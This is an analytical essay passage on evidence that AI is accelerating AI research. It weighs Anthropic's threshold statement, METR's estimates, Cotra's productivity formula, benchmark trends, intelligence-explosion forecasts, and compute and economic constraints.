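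As Zinner explains, the policy's threshold is met when models improve twice as fast as they would if AI played no significant part in the research. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Faster progress from hiring or buying chips alone would not count. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough either, because it would not by itself double the pace of progress.

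Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling. Its November statement relied on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

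In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

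This statement deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview, particularly because METR reached a similar estimate with its own analysis. The statement appears among warnings about risk, and the company is legally liable for misleading investors, although it also has a reason to describe its technology as powerful when it is selling shares.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

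If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the parts that Anthropic removed.

AI improves when companies train it with more computing power and when researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose better methods initially supply two of every three units of progress and more computing power supplies the third. For progress to double to six units while computing power still supplies only one, better methods have to supply five, so researchers have to find them 2.5 times as fast. If the two sources initially contribute equally, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast.

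Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments also need computing power. In Cotra's simple formula, where the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to

√(labour × experiments)

If the supply of experiments stays on its old trend, labour must become about six times as productive for research to go 2.5 times as fast, and nine times as productive for it to go three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the required productivity multiple at four to nine. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra thinks the multiple needed by now may be about ten. Anthropic's staff report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

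That agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The formula is also uncertain, because its result would be much higher if experiments mattered more than labour.

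Tests of individual research skills are a more direct measure. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding program ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. AI efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

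Choosing experiments well yields more useful results from limited computing power. If the 2.3-fold advantage held in a real laboratory, the same computers would support 2.3 times as many useful experiments, and research would go about 1.5 times as fast by Cotra's formula. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the recruited experts may not be as good as the people who design the most advanced models.

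METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI completes half the time. METR (2026) found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year. With an older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days, so the choice of tasks alone changes the estimated pace by about a fifth. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure. As AI takes on longer tasks, researchers have to design tasks that take skilled people days or weeks, and time people doing them.

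### Whether computing power will stop the acceleration

The supply of computing power is the most likely obstacle to further acceleration, because a company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can build a data centre. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. That finding is hard to assess because Anthropic removed the details.

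Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he previously thought. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The first step now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in labour. The third looks slightly stronger. For the second step, a doubling of progress without faster growth in computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, which hold that extra labour makes almost no difference without extra experiments. But a shortage of experiments could still appear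 once labour has increased much further. He also thinks some new methods may emerge only in much larger models, which need more chips.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Even the one who expected it soonest had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

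Such a large revision after one report shows how much the forecast depends on recent data. Cotra also notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The observed pace about doubled over twelve months. This does not yet show whether each further improvement will produce a larger one, which is the condition returns to research have to meet.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it already wants more computing power than it has. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments could relieve a shortage, but they also show that AI research cannot grow for long without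 money from customers or investors.

### Why research could speed up first

AI research can accelerate years before the economy does. A company can use a better model on its own research without persuading customers or waiting for regulators. AI researchers are also a tiny share of the world's workforce, so even a tenfold rise in their output would hardly affect productivity statistics directly.

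The effect on the rest of the economy depends on whether other organisations can use better models. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks that longer stretches of autonomous work alone will not persuade companies to hand over control. A manager needs to know how often an AI fails and who is liable for its mistakes, and a time horizon defined by a 50% success rate is little help with either. Epoch AI's mixed results also suggest that progress in programming and mathematics may not carry over to most jobs.

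For these reasons, AI research could keep accelerating while world product grew at about its present rate. Bottlenecks in the wider economy would then limit AI research too, because the companies have promised to buy far more chips than their present income can pay for. If AI did not raise their customers' output enough to justify the cost, investors would eventually stop covering the difference, and the supply of computing power would grow more slowly. An intelligence explosion might be over before that happened if it needed only better software, but if it needed many more chips, it would depend on AI first producing some of the expected economic growth.
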